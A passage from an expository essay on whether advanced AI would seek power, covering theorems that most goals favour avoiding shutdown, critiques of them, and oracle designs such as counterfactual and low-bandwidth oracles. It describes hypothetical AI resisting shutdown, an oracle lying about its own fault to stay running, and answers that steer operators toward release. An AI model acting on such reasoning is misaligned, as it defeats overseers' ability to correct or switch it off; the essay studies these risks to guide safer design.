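- If it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good to it as *B*.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse its preference between them.

One can then give every outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*) so that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has a higher expected value of *u*. A superintelligent system would presumably avoid sure losses like those of Omohundro's circling driver, and so would maximise some utility function. That may not be enough to conclude that it would also have a goal and reasons to seek power.

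The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argues that maximising a utility function does not imply having a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any program, one such function assigns 1 to a complete history of observations and actions if every action is the one the program would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The program always scores 1, the maximum. A robot that twitches at random intervals set by its code therefore maximises a utility function, and so does a program that displays routes and then waits. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could value that history above all others.

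The objection is logically correct. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls it technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals, and Grace also argues against Shah. Training provides one such connection. Shah's utility function ranks whole histories, whereas the argument for power-seeking needs an agent that cares about results. Someone who values driving in circles loses nothing by doing so. But developers who use reinforcement learning usually reward results, so a program that went in circles would score badly, and training would change it.

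This restores some pressure towards goals, but that pressure comes mostly from the rewards developers choose rather than from the theorem, so a different kind of training might not produce it. Shah thinks a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default, for economic reasons. But he denies that it has to be, and he wants researchers to look for useful designs that aren't goal-directed.

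Google Maps plans without having goals in Grace's sense. It searches through routes but does nothing to protect or enlarge itself. A critic can answer that it works from a road map that programmers gave it, while a general planner would have to build its own model of the world. The planner would learn from an accurate model that money, computers and people's cooperation are useful. This is a good reason to think a planner could discover the value of resources, but it doesn't explain how the discovery would lead to action, because in Karnofsky's design the discovery only changes the plan on the screen.

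Gwern suggests that a route planner might act beyond its display because planners that tackle hard problems must also plan their own planning. They decide which calculations to run and which data to consult, and carry out these small decisions without anyone's approval. Such a process might find a dangerous instrumental strategy and execute it. Gwern regarded this as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Writing an agent's lines is much less than seizing a computer in the middle of a calculation, so the suggestion remains a conjecture. Unlike the rest of his case, though, it doesn't require anyone to decide to give the planner more power.

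### Drexler's bounded services

In 2019 Drexler proposed an alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, which lets AI systems act but limits each one's job. He argued that people could get very advanced capabilities from many task-specific systems working together, without building a single general agent.

Shah illustrates the idea with two services. One produces good plans for reaching a given goal within an hour. The other takes a plan, spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for what follows. Each service may pursue a goal while it runs, but neither optimises over the long term. Unlike Karnofsky's proposal, which restricts a system's outputs, this design restricts how far ahead its objective extends.

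The time limit can fail if designers handle it carelessly. A chain of hour-long services can carry on a project for years if each service's instructions include the project's purpose. Designers could also bring back the long-term objective by rewarding the services for their total success over all time, a version Shah explicitly sets aside. Even with a correct time limit, a capable system could still do damage within the hour, as in the example of the oracle with a single question.

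Drexler offered services as an alternative to agents, not as proof that agents would never appear. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his remark that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". People could assemble services into an agent if they wanted one, so the proposal leaves open whether they will choose the alternative.

### Why people give planners the means to act

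Gwern expects people to want agents. He argues that drivers want to arrive without driving, rather than to get excellent directions. Yudkowsky had similarly objected that Karnofsky noticed only the software that talks to people. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, and cars correct skids without first displaying a suggestion.

Part of the advantage is speed. If a person's review takes up a fraction *f* of the time a process needs, then by Amdahl's law, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times as fast. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm only doubles the system's speed. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the planner gets faster.

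The person may also stop adding anything. In advanced chess, where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the machine's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. Chess has clear rules and a clear winner, so people can quickly see when a machine is better. In a field where results take years to judge, an owner could remove the reviewer long before learning whether the reviewer was useful.

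Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A learning system does better if it can choose which data to study and how long to think, much as a medical trial that adapts to early results can often finish with fewer patients. He adds a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to refrain from acting, because an agent can always behave as a tool. The proof compares only the best performance each can reach and leaves out the harm an agent might do while it learns. Many of his examples also involve choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine, and a developer can allow those without letting the system send emails or spend money.

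Shah also argues that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less economically efficient than it looks, so a safer design does not have to match it in every other respect. He concedes that people may build the dangerous system anyway, because they underestimate the risk or are racing a competitor. Karnofsky had already considered such a race in 2012. He wrote that a programmer who released an agent to get ahead would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching such agents.

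Steve Byrnes responded to the economic argument in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019). He assumed that researchers had learned to build an honest, capable oracle, and asked whether society could stop there. If the oracle was too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one. He argued that some more powerful and less safe design will always tempt somebody, so society must eventually agree on a stopping point. He considered oracles a good one because a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into a free-roaming agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent. A rule that such systems may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen" would also be simple enough for outside auditors to check.

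Byrnes makes a persuasive case for a clear rule, but a rule about pixels does not stop people from carrying out whatever recommendations appear on the screen. He would still have allowed narrow automated systems to act, and a commenter predicted that a company that had profited from each upgrade would insist that its latest system was still narrow. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

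Developers have also built AI systems that act. Within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a computer's command line. In early 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on its user's behalf, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits a programmer's files and runs commands. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories are pushing for agents because they make business sense and users want them, much as Gwern had predicted. By 2026 people were giving personal assistants access to their accounts, and laboratories were testing agents that could attack computer networks. Some products still only display a plan. Google Maps shows routes to people who drive themselves, while Waymo, which has the same parent company, sells rides in self-driving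 cars.

This record supports the forecast about what people would choose to build. The spread of agents is not evidence for the same supplement's further claim that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Operator can click on web pages because OpenAI built it to do so, and its release gives no indication of whether a planner with only a screen would look for some other way to act.

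## An agent in a small maze that can be switched off

In Russell's example, a coffee machine disables the human who might switch it off. A machine rewarded for sitting idle would have no reason to do this, and the example doesn't show how many goals are like fetching coffee and how many are like idling. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) treated this as a counting problem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in many simple environments where the agent can be shut down, staying on is the better strategy for most of the goals it might have. Alexander Turner, the lead author, was then at Oregon State University, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

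The agent's assigned channel in these environments is a short list of moves. It cannot make any other move, so the theorem concerns only whether it would use permitted moves to avoid shutdown.

### The maze and the agent's patience

In a simplified version of the paper's main example, an agent stands at a junction. One move shuts it down for good, and the other takes it into a corridor that leads to a red room and a blue room. It can stay in either room forever.

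Like Russell's model, this is a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states and a fixed probability of each next state given the present state and action. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent receives at each step it spends there. The agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward after it has shut down, which lets the model represent a goal that favours being off.

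A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the largest total reward after discounting. Discounting multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, while one with γ = 0 considers only the next step.

Suppose the reward per step is 0.7 for shutdown, 0 for the corridor, 0.9 for the red room and 0.2 for the blue room, and the discount factor is γ. Counting from the next step, shutting down earns 0.7/(1 − γ). Going to the red room earns 0.9γ/(1 − γ), because the agent spends the first step in the corridor. At γ = 0.5 the totals are 1.4 and 0.9, so the agent shuts down. At γ = 0.9 they are 7 and 8.1, so it goes to the red room. When γ is close enough to 1, the step in the corridor no longer affects the choice, and the agent chooses the state with the highest reward among those where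 it can stay.

Suppose an observer doesn't know the agent's goal and treats the reward of each state as an independent draw from one continuous distribution. The patient agent shuts down only if the shutdown state has the highest reward of the three states where it could end up. Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent stays on with probability 2/3. With *n* rooms the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.9 for nine rooms. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the shutdown state with the corridor, so it stays on with probability 1/2 however many rooms there are.

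### What "power" and "most" mean

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it for a state *s* as follows:

power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula averages over the possible reward functions *R*, and *V* is the largest discounted total reward the agent could earn from *s* under each one. The formula subtracts the reward of *s* because the agent is already there and can't affect that reward. The factor in front gives an amount per step, because the total over an endless future would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

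If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The red room has a power of 2/3, because the blue room is one step away and the agent can settle in the better of the two. The original maze also has a less convenient room with two states, one of which the agent can occupy only every other step. That room has a power of 7/12, or about 0.58, for a very patient agent.

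The red room's power of 2/3 happens to equal the probability that staying on is best, but power is an average reward and the probability is a share of goals. An optimal agent doesn't always move towards more power, even on this definition. In an example in the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. Going northeast leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of the three. Northeast is still the better move with probability 2/3, because the best end state is usually one of those two and going north would be a detour.

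The share of goals that favour staying on depends on which goals the observer considers likely, so "most" also needs a definition. For example, if the only reward in the maze were for shutdown, shutdown would be the most powerful state. To avoid choosing a distribution over goals, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 can be arranged among the three end states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in two of them, so a patient agent shuts down in those two and stays on in the other four.

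The proof pairs each arrangement in which shutdown is best with one in which staying on is best, by swapping the rewards for shutdown and the red room. No two starting arrangements produce the same result, so at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. A similar pairing works in larger environments if the options open to an agent that survives include a relabelled copy of the options open to one that doesn't. In Pac-Man, a ghost's attack leads to a single game-over screen, while an agent that escapes can still reach thousands of endings. Most ways of assigning rewards to those endings make escape the better choice, though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

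The theorem concerns where a patient agent settles, and the agent may pass through other states on the way. A robot might idle in the middle of a room for a while, but it is unlikely to have a goal that makes it stay on that exact spot forever. The paper also includes a conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The proof doesn't cover this conjecture, because the maze contains no resources or other agents. The paper states that its results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

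### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies, but the counting argument doesn't require optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that it requires retargetability instead. A decision procedure is retargetable if, when one of its settings leads it to choose shutdown, rearranging that setting would lead it to choose something else. If every setting that leads to shutdown has *n* distinct rearrangements that avoid it, then at least *n* times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it.

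Retargetability is a weak condition that even an agent with no goals can meet. One of the paper's examples is a Pac-Man player whose setting is a whole number from 1 to 6. It runs into the ghost only if the number is 1, so it survives under five of the six settings. A player that runs into the ghost under every setting isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are more retargetable, meaning that developers can aim them at more outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the first room, and no rearrangement of the rewards they considered would have made it leave. Go-Explore, a later method, explores far more of the game, so developers can aim it at many more outcomes, most of them outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli infer that once training is good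 enough, most reward settings will produce agents that seek power in the real world, though they label part of this reasoning as speculation. Their argument shows that a method capable of producing useful agents could also produce ones that avoid shutdown. Since developers don't choose rewards by rearranging them at random, how often this would happen depends on which rewards they do choose.

Training also rules out many goals, because it would have changed an agent whose goal made it fail. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the remaining goals, which they call the training-compatible goal set. These are the reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Reach the coin"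 and "reach the end" fit that training equally well. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on, but can't return to any state it saw in training. The rewards of the unfamiliar states didn't affect its behaviour in training, so any rearrangement of them gives another goal that fits the training just as well. This allows the count to go ahead.

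In the model, the shutdown state gives its reward only once, while a state the agent can revisit gives its reward on every visit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight to a room and stays there collects a discounted total of ten times the room's reward. If the reward is 5 for shutdown and 0.4 for the room, the agent accepts shutdown, because staying in the room would total only 4. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent avoids shutdown, because shutdown gives 0.4 and the room totals 50. With *n* such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts under which the agent avoids it, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals.

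Krakovna and Kramar's result depends heavily on two of the simplifying assumptions they list. One is that no reward is negative. If the agent lost a point per step in every room, it would lose ten points over ten discounted steps, and would prefer to take a single penalty for shutdown. An agent trained to finish quickly may have a goal of this kind.

The other assumption is that training picks the agent's goal at random from the compatible set. The CoinRun agent's behaviour gives some reason to doubt this. It seems to have learned that the far end of a level is good, and it applied this to levels it had never seen. A goal that gives every unfamiliar state a separate, unrelated value would have fitted its training equally well. There are vastly more goals of that sort, but nothing suggests that the agent learned one. If goals usually rest on general features, such as the far end of a level,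 the value of an unfamiliar shutdown state depends on what the agent learned about similar situations. Counting goals with unrelated values then gives the wrong odds that the agent will avoid shutdown. The true odds could still be high, because an agent that learned "keep scoring points" would avoid shutdown, although it would accept shutdown if it had learned "do what the operators ask" instead.

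On his website, TurnTrout, Turner himself calls the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" and recommends the 2022 paper as the better way to explain the concern to machine-learning researchers. That paper already included the caution that reward changes a network during training without ensuring that the network ends up pursuing reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) rejects a well-known counting argument about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well in training while hiding other goals. The shutdown theorems are a different argument, and their mathematics is unaffected. But the same difficulty arises when somebody uses them to forecast what training will produce, because the number of possible goals of some kind is a poor guide to how often training leads to them.

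### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad criticizes the 2021 theorem, though he expects many of his points to apply to its successors. He again disputes the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad first objects to what he calls premise shifting. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which matters to the catastrophic argument mainly at a late stage, as a reply to people who say that humans could switch off a dangerous system. The theorem does not show that the system would be dangerous to begin with. An agent with plenty of power, in the sense of being well placed to achieve its goals, might use it to help people, save whales or drink green tea. Thorstad also considers whether keeping options open would lead an agent to take as many resources as it could. He replies that an agent can value its options, as people do, without causing a catastrophe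 to protect them.

This is a fair objection to inferring the end of humanity from the maze, but it is weaker against the claim that an AI would overstep in limited ways, such as steering operators away from the off switch.

The second challenge concerns how durable the threat is. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, for example. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. Thorstad gives no figures, but we can calculate some using the simplified maze. Suppose Dreamland has eight states, the agent can settle in any of them, and the red and blue rooms are still available. Eight of the ten places where the agent can end up are then in Dreamland. If rewards are again independent draws from one distribution, a patient agent enters Dreamland with probability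 0.8, whereas it chose the single shutdown state with probability 1/3.

A defender can accept this, which would give developers an easy safety measure, or reply that an intelligent agent would see that eight ways of counting sheep are much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If all eight Dreamland states share a single value, they count as one place to end up, and the probability of entering falls from 0.8 to 1/3. The result therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the world and on which differences the agent cares about.

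Some of the original argument can be saved. Many imaginable goals are about things that vary in the world outside Dreamland, such as how many proofs have been found or how much coffee has been delivered, while Dreamland offers only sheep. An agent with such a goal would want to stay outside. But this reply requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to require that.

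Thorstad calls his third challenge "motivational inertness". An agent that values shutdown at 3, the states of one room at 2 and those of another at 1 will shut down. Most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad doubts this for any agent that can learn values. His example is an old lady who needs help crossing a street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. It is mathematically possible for him to have had these values swapped, but it was not mere luck that he didn't. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them rank a crime highest, but that doesn't make him any more likely to become a criminal.

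The example works because Thorstad's upbringing dealt with robbery, directly or through similar cases. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns situations that training never reached, so the example arguably doesn't apply to it. But people carry their values into unfamiliar situations, and the theorem assumes that agents don't, because it treats the values of unfamiliar states as unrelated to those of familiar ones. Whether AI systems carry their values over is an empirical question. Experiments that confront language models with a shutdown address it more directly than counting can.

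Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that power-seeking is to be expected when there is no prior information, but that people do have some, since designers usually try to specify a good reward. They added that a good reward might be hard to specify. The case for expecting power-seeking therefore depends less on the theorem than on an argument that designers will fail in a way that leads to it.

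### How far ignorance of the goal can take a prediction

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a similarly limited conclusion. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he uses decision theory to examine which means we should expect an agent to favour if we don't know its goals. Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent, including, as Thorstad reports, preserving options. But he argues that disempowering humans might close options off, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He also distinguishes a tendency to keep an option open from a tendency to make it as secure as possible. He argues that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what they want. The philosopher Nate Sharadin is sceptical of instrumental convergence arguments more generally.

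Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He thinks the existing theorems assume too much about rewards and environments, so he uses decision trees instead. In these, an agent makes a finite series of choices, interrupted by chance events, until it reaches an outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random in the weak sense that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high value, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

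A position in the tree gives the agent access to a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. In the simplest of Tarsney's four definitions, one position confers more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proves that a random agent choosing between two such positions is more likely than not to take the more powerful one. If that position extends the other's lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it and will accept some small risk to get there. Money, energy and computing power come close to meeting this condition if they help with nearly any aim.

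Survival fits the simplest definition. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so the only lottery left to it is whatever the world does without it. An agent that survives could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also choose others.

Gallow had warned that on some definitions it is trivially true that power is useful, and Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary. He thinks they are still informative, partly because they imply that an agent may accept some loss to gain power. A more serious limitation is that in real choices one option seldom offers everything the other does and more, since taking one job, for example, means giving up another. Two of his definitions therefore allow relabelling, so that a position can count as more powerful even when it leads to different outcomes, but they still leave many pairs of options unranked.

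He proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and also predict which ones random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second, so it chooses the second. Which position most agents would want therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

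The difficulty nearly disappears if one option offers almost absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would want such power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. Tarsney concludes that convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of a superhuman system with a real chance of dominating the world than to that of one agent among many rivals. For an agent with many rivals, pursuing power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

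He also distinguishes having power from taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. People have a reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when the attempt lowers its reward, but this can be calculated for the small maze. Suppose rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and resisting shutdown reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 per step for as long as it runs, because of the effort or because it dislikes defying its operators. The probability that staying on is best then drops from 0.67 to about 0.47 with two rooms, and from 0.89 to 0.69 with eight. It can't rise above 0.8 however many rooms there are, because under one goal in five, shutdown is worth more than 0.8, and no room is worth more than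 that after the reduction.

The original count doesn't measure how strongly each goal favours avoiding shutdown, and a large majority can favour it while very few favour it strongly. If all the rewards lay between 0.999 and 1, for example, two-thirds of goals would still favour staying on, but a penalty of 0.001 for doing so would cancel the advantage for every one of them.

### When the only moves are answers

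An oracle's moves are the answers it could display, rather than steps between rooms. Applying the theorems to it requires deciding whether its goal is about the answers themselves or about what happens after it displays them.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the favoured first move depends on whether the agent's goal concerns actions or outcomes. The player begins with five possible moves, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that all of them except climbing down the ladder are fatal. If the goal gives a reward to each first move, four-fifths of the rearrangements favour a fatal move, because four of the five moves are fatal. If the goal concerns the screen the agent eventually reaches, most rearrangements favour the ladder, because it leads to most screens. Turner and Tadepalli list goals about actions among the cases where their results seem less worrying, but add that such systems would also be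 less useful. A question-answering system may be an exception, since a good answer is often all its users want.

Suppose operators ask an oracle whether it has a serious fault. If it answers yes, they will switch it off. If it answers no, they will install it permanently in a hospital, a bank or a university, whichever it recommends. These are four lasting end states, and a patient oracle with a randomly chosen goal about them does best by answering no in three cases out of four, whether or not it has the fault. It would be steering people through its assigned output. If its goal is only that the present answer be true, it answers yes when it has the fault, however many institutions it could be installed in.

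The theorems thus give some support to myopic goals. But an oracle that values its lifetime total of true answers may give one false answer about a fault if that lets it answer a million later questions.

Even an oracle with a long-term goal must know what effect each answer would have in order to pursue that goal. The agent in the 2021 theorem knows its whole maze. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that has to learn by trial and error. If it goes left, it soon finds two end states. If it goes right, it could in principle reach three, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number, so in practice it finds only one. The learner therefore has more power on the left, although an agent with full knowledge would have more on the right. An oracle that knows little about its readers is in the learner's position. Some short message might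 persuade the operators to leave it running for good, but vastly more messages would not. Its usable power grows as it gets better at predicting people.

The theorems cover only the actions included in the model. A mathematician can add "exploit a flaw in the display software" to the oracle's list of actions, connect it to many further states, and prove that most long-term goals favour it. But a trained system may have no representation of that action, just as a chess program has no representation of its off switch.

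## A forecaster whose predictions change what they predict

An oracle can affect the world even if its display software has no flaws, because people act on what it displays. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money, which may then cause the bank to fail. A prediction is performative if publishing it changes what it predicts. An oracle that makes such predictions may have a reason to steer events through its answers, even if its only objective is to make its present answer accurate.

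### Forecasts that stay correct once people hear them

Social scientists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes his definition, in which a false belief leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. A forecast can also make itself false, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and stay home. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that such reactions make correct public predictions of social events impossible.

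In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked whether some public prediction would still prove correct if people believed it. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), all three used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, to answer Morgenstern.

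Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the chance that the forecaster announces. Announcing 0.8 keeps so many drivers at home that the true chance falls to 0.32, while announcing 0.2 leaves it at 0.68. Announcing 0.5 makes the true chance 0.5, so the forecast is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. On a graph of the true chance against the announced chance, a self-consistent forecast is a point where the curve meets the diagonal. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal at least once.

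If the curve has a jump, it can miss the diagonal, and then no forecast is correct. For example, if drivers stay at home whenever the announced chance is at least one half, the true chance might be 0.2 after those announcements and 0.8 after any lower one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a market economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating prediction. For an oracle, though, it is more troubling if several correct predictions exist.

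### A forecast that raises a company's profit

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give an example in which investors and customers respond to a forecast of a company's profit. The actual profit is 0.7 times what it would have been without a forecast, plus 0.6 times the forecast. If the profit would have been 6 without a forecast, a forecast of 6 raises it to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low.

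A forecast *f* is correct only if *f* = 4.2 + 0.6*f*, which gives *f* = 4.2/0.4 = 10.5. A forecaster that kept replacing its forecast with the latest result would approach 10.5 gradually, through 6, 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53. An oracle with a good model of investors could announce 10.5 straight away. The company would then make 75 percent more than if the oracle had made no forecast, although nobody asked the oracle to help the company.

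Whether this counts as steering is debatable. Only one forecast is self-consistent, so an oracle that aims to be right can't choose between outcomes, and its readers do learn what will happen. If two forecasts were self-consistent, the oracle would be choosing which future its readers get.

Armstrong and O'Rourke design for a worse case, in which at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. They chose this pessimistic assumption because a design that is safe against an oracle with that skill and goal should also be safe against a weaker one.

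### The arrow that creates the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem with arrows running from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) includes one for a question-answering system. Its nodes are the query, the answer, the later state of the world, and the reward. An arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the developers check the answer against what happened.

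They prove that a system can gain from influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. The path must remain after removing the arrows for information that would not improve the system's decision. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to steer the world because an arrow runs from the world to its reward, and it can do so because another arrow runs from its answer to the world. Their example is a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company collapses, and the system is rewarded for being correct.

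The oracle with a mathematical conjecture has no such means, and neither does a system in ordinary supervised learning, which learns from examples with known answers. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the system's outputs cannot change those answers during training. They expect the system to keep acting after deployment as if its outputs had no effect, whether or not they do. But outputs can affect the answers used in training if developers train a stock forecaster on prices that traders set after reading its forecasts.

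A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The theorem guarantees that the influence would be worthwhile under some set of probabilities, but it may not be worthwhile under the actual ones. The diagram also cannot show whether training produces a system that exploits the incentive. Recommenders and chatbots provide better evidence on that question.

### An oracle that earns nothing for the answers people read

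Developers could remove the incentive by always shutting the oracle down, with no reward, before anybody reads its answer, but then the oracle would have no reason to give a useful answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this problem with a random draw. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read its forecast. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads the forecast. An automated system instead stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

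In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, the usual case has no arrows into the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the world. An erasure instead removes the arrow that runs from the answer to the world. The oracle would still gain if the world matched its answer, but the answer can't make that happen because nobody reads it.

The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is the forecast, *F* is the true value, and *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means its average is highest when the forecaster reports the value it expects. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². Every forecast that people read earns zero, so only the erasures affect which forecast is best, however rare they are. The best forecast for the company that would have made 6 is therefore 6. Publishing it still raises the profit to 7.8, but the oracle did not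 select it for that effect.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a forecast, the companies would have made between 0 and 25, and each published forecast changed the profit according to the formula above. The network learned only from erasures, and its error went to zero in those cases but not on published forecasts. The formula implies that once the network had learned the undisturbed profits, every profitable company made 30 percent more than its published forecast. The most profitable, forecast to make 25, made 32.5.

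The experiment shows that, under this design, readers get a forecast that their own reaction makes wrong. It doesn't test whether an oracle without the design would have manipulated them, because the network never received feedback on published forecasts. The oracle also learns slowly. If one episode in a hundred is an erasure, it learns from only one question in a hundred.

The design also restricts what people can ask. If they want to know whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to try the treatment even during erasures, or the automated system will have no outcome to score. And if people respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, the first oracle's best forecast is about a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence the design was supposed to exclude.

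*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasures into the oracle's planning. The oracle works out its answer using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer to real people. Developers no longer have to hide any answers. But the oracle must predict how people would behave in front of a blank screen, and its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions, because those answers told them no more about the current question than a blank screen would.

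### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list written by its developers, who include only answers they are confident could not lead to its release. In the most extreme version, the list is just "yes" and "no". People still read every answer, and the developers still score it against what happens afterwards, so an answer can still affect the outcome it is scored against.

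The reward must depend only on the next answer. An oracle rewarded for a whole series of answers could choose ones that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose developers trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could get 5 bits from each of two oracles, but the combined message might be one they would never have listed as an option. Splitting the question this way is safe only if they can score the first oracle and shut it down before running the second.

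Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone of anything, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the oracle must name which of two shares will rise more next week. If it named neither, one would rise by 5 percent and the other by 3 percent. If naming a share adds 1 percentage point to its rise, the weaker share could reach only 4 percent, so the stronger one is the only correct answer. If naming a share adds 4 points, the weaker share would rise by 7 percent when named, more than the other's 5, so either answer would come true.

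Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by announcing it. The oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it, and it can do this even when its answer is a single word chosen from a list.

### Whether people want the undisturbed forecast

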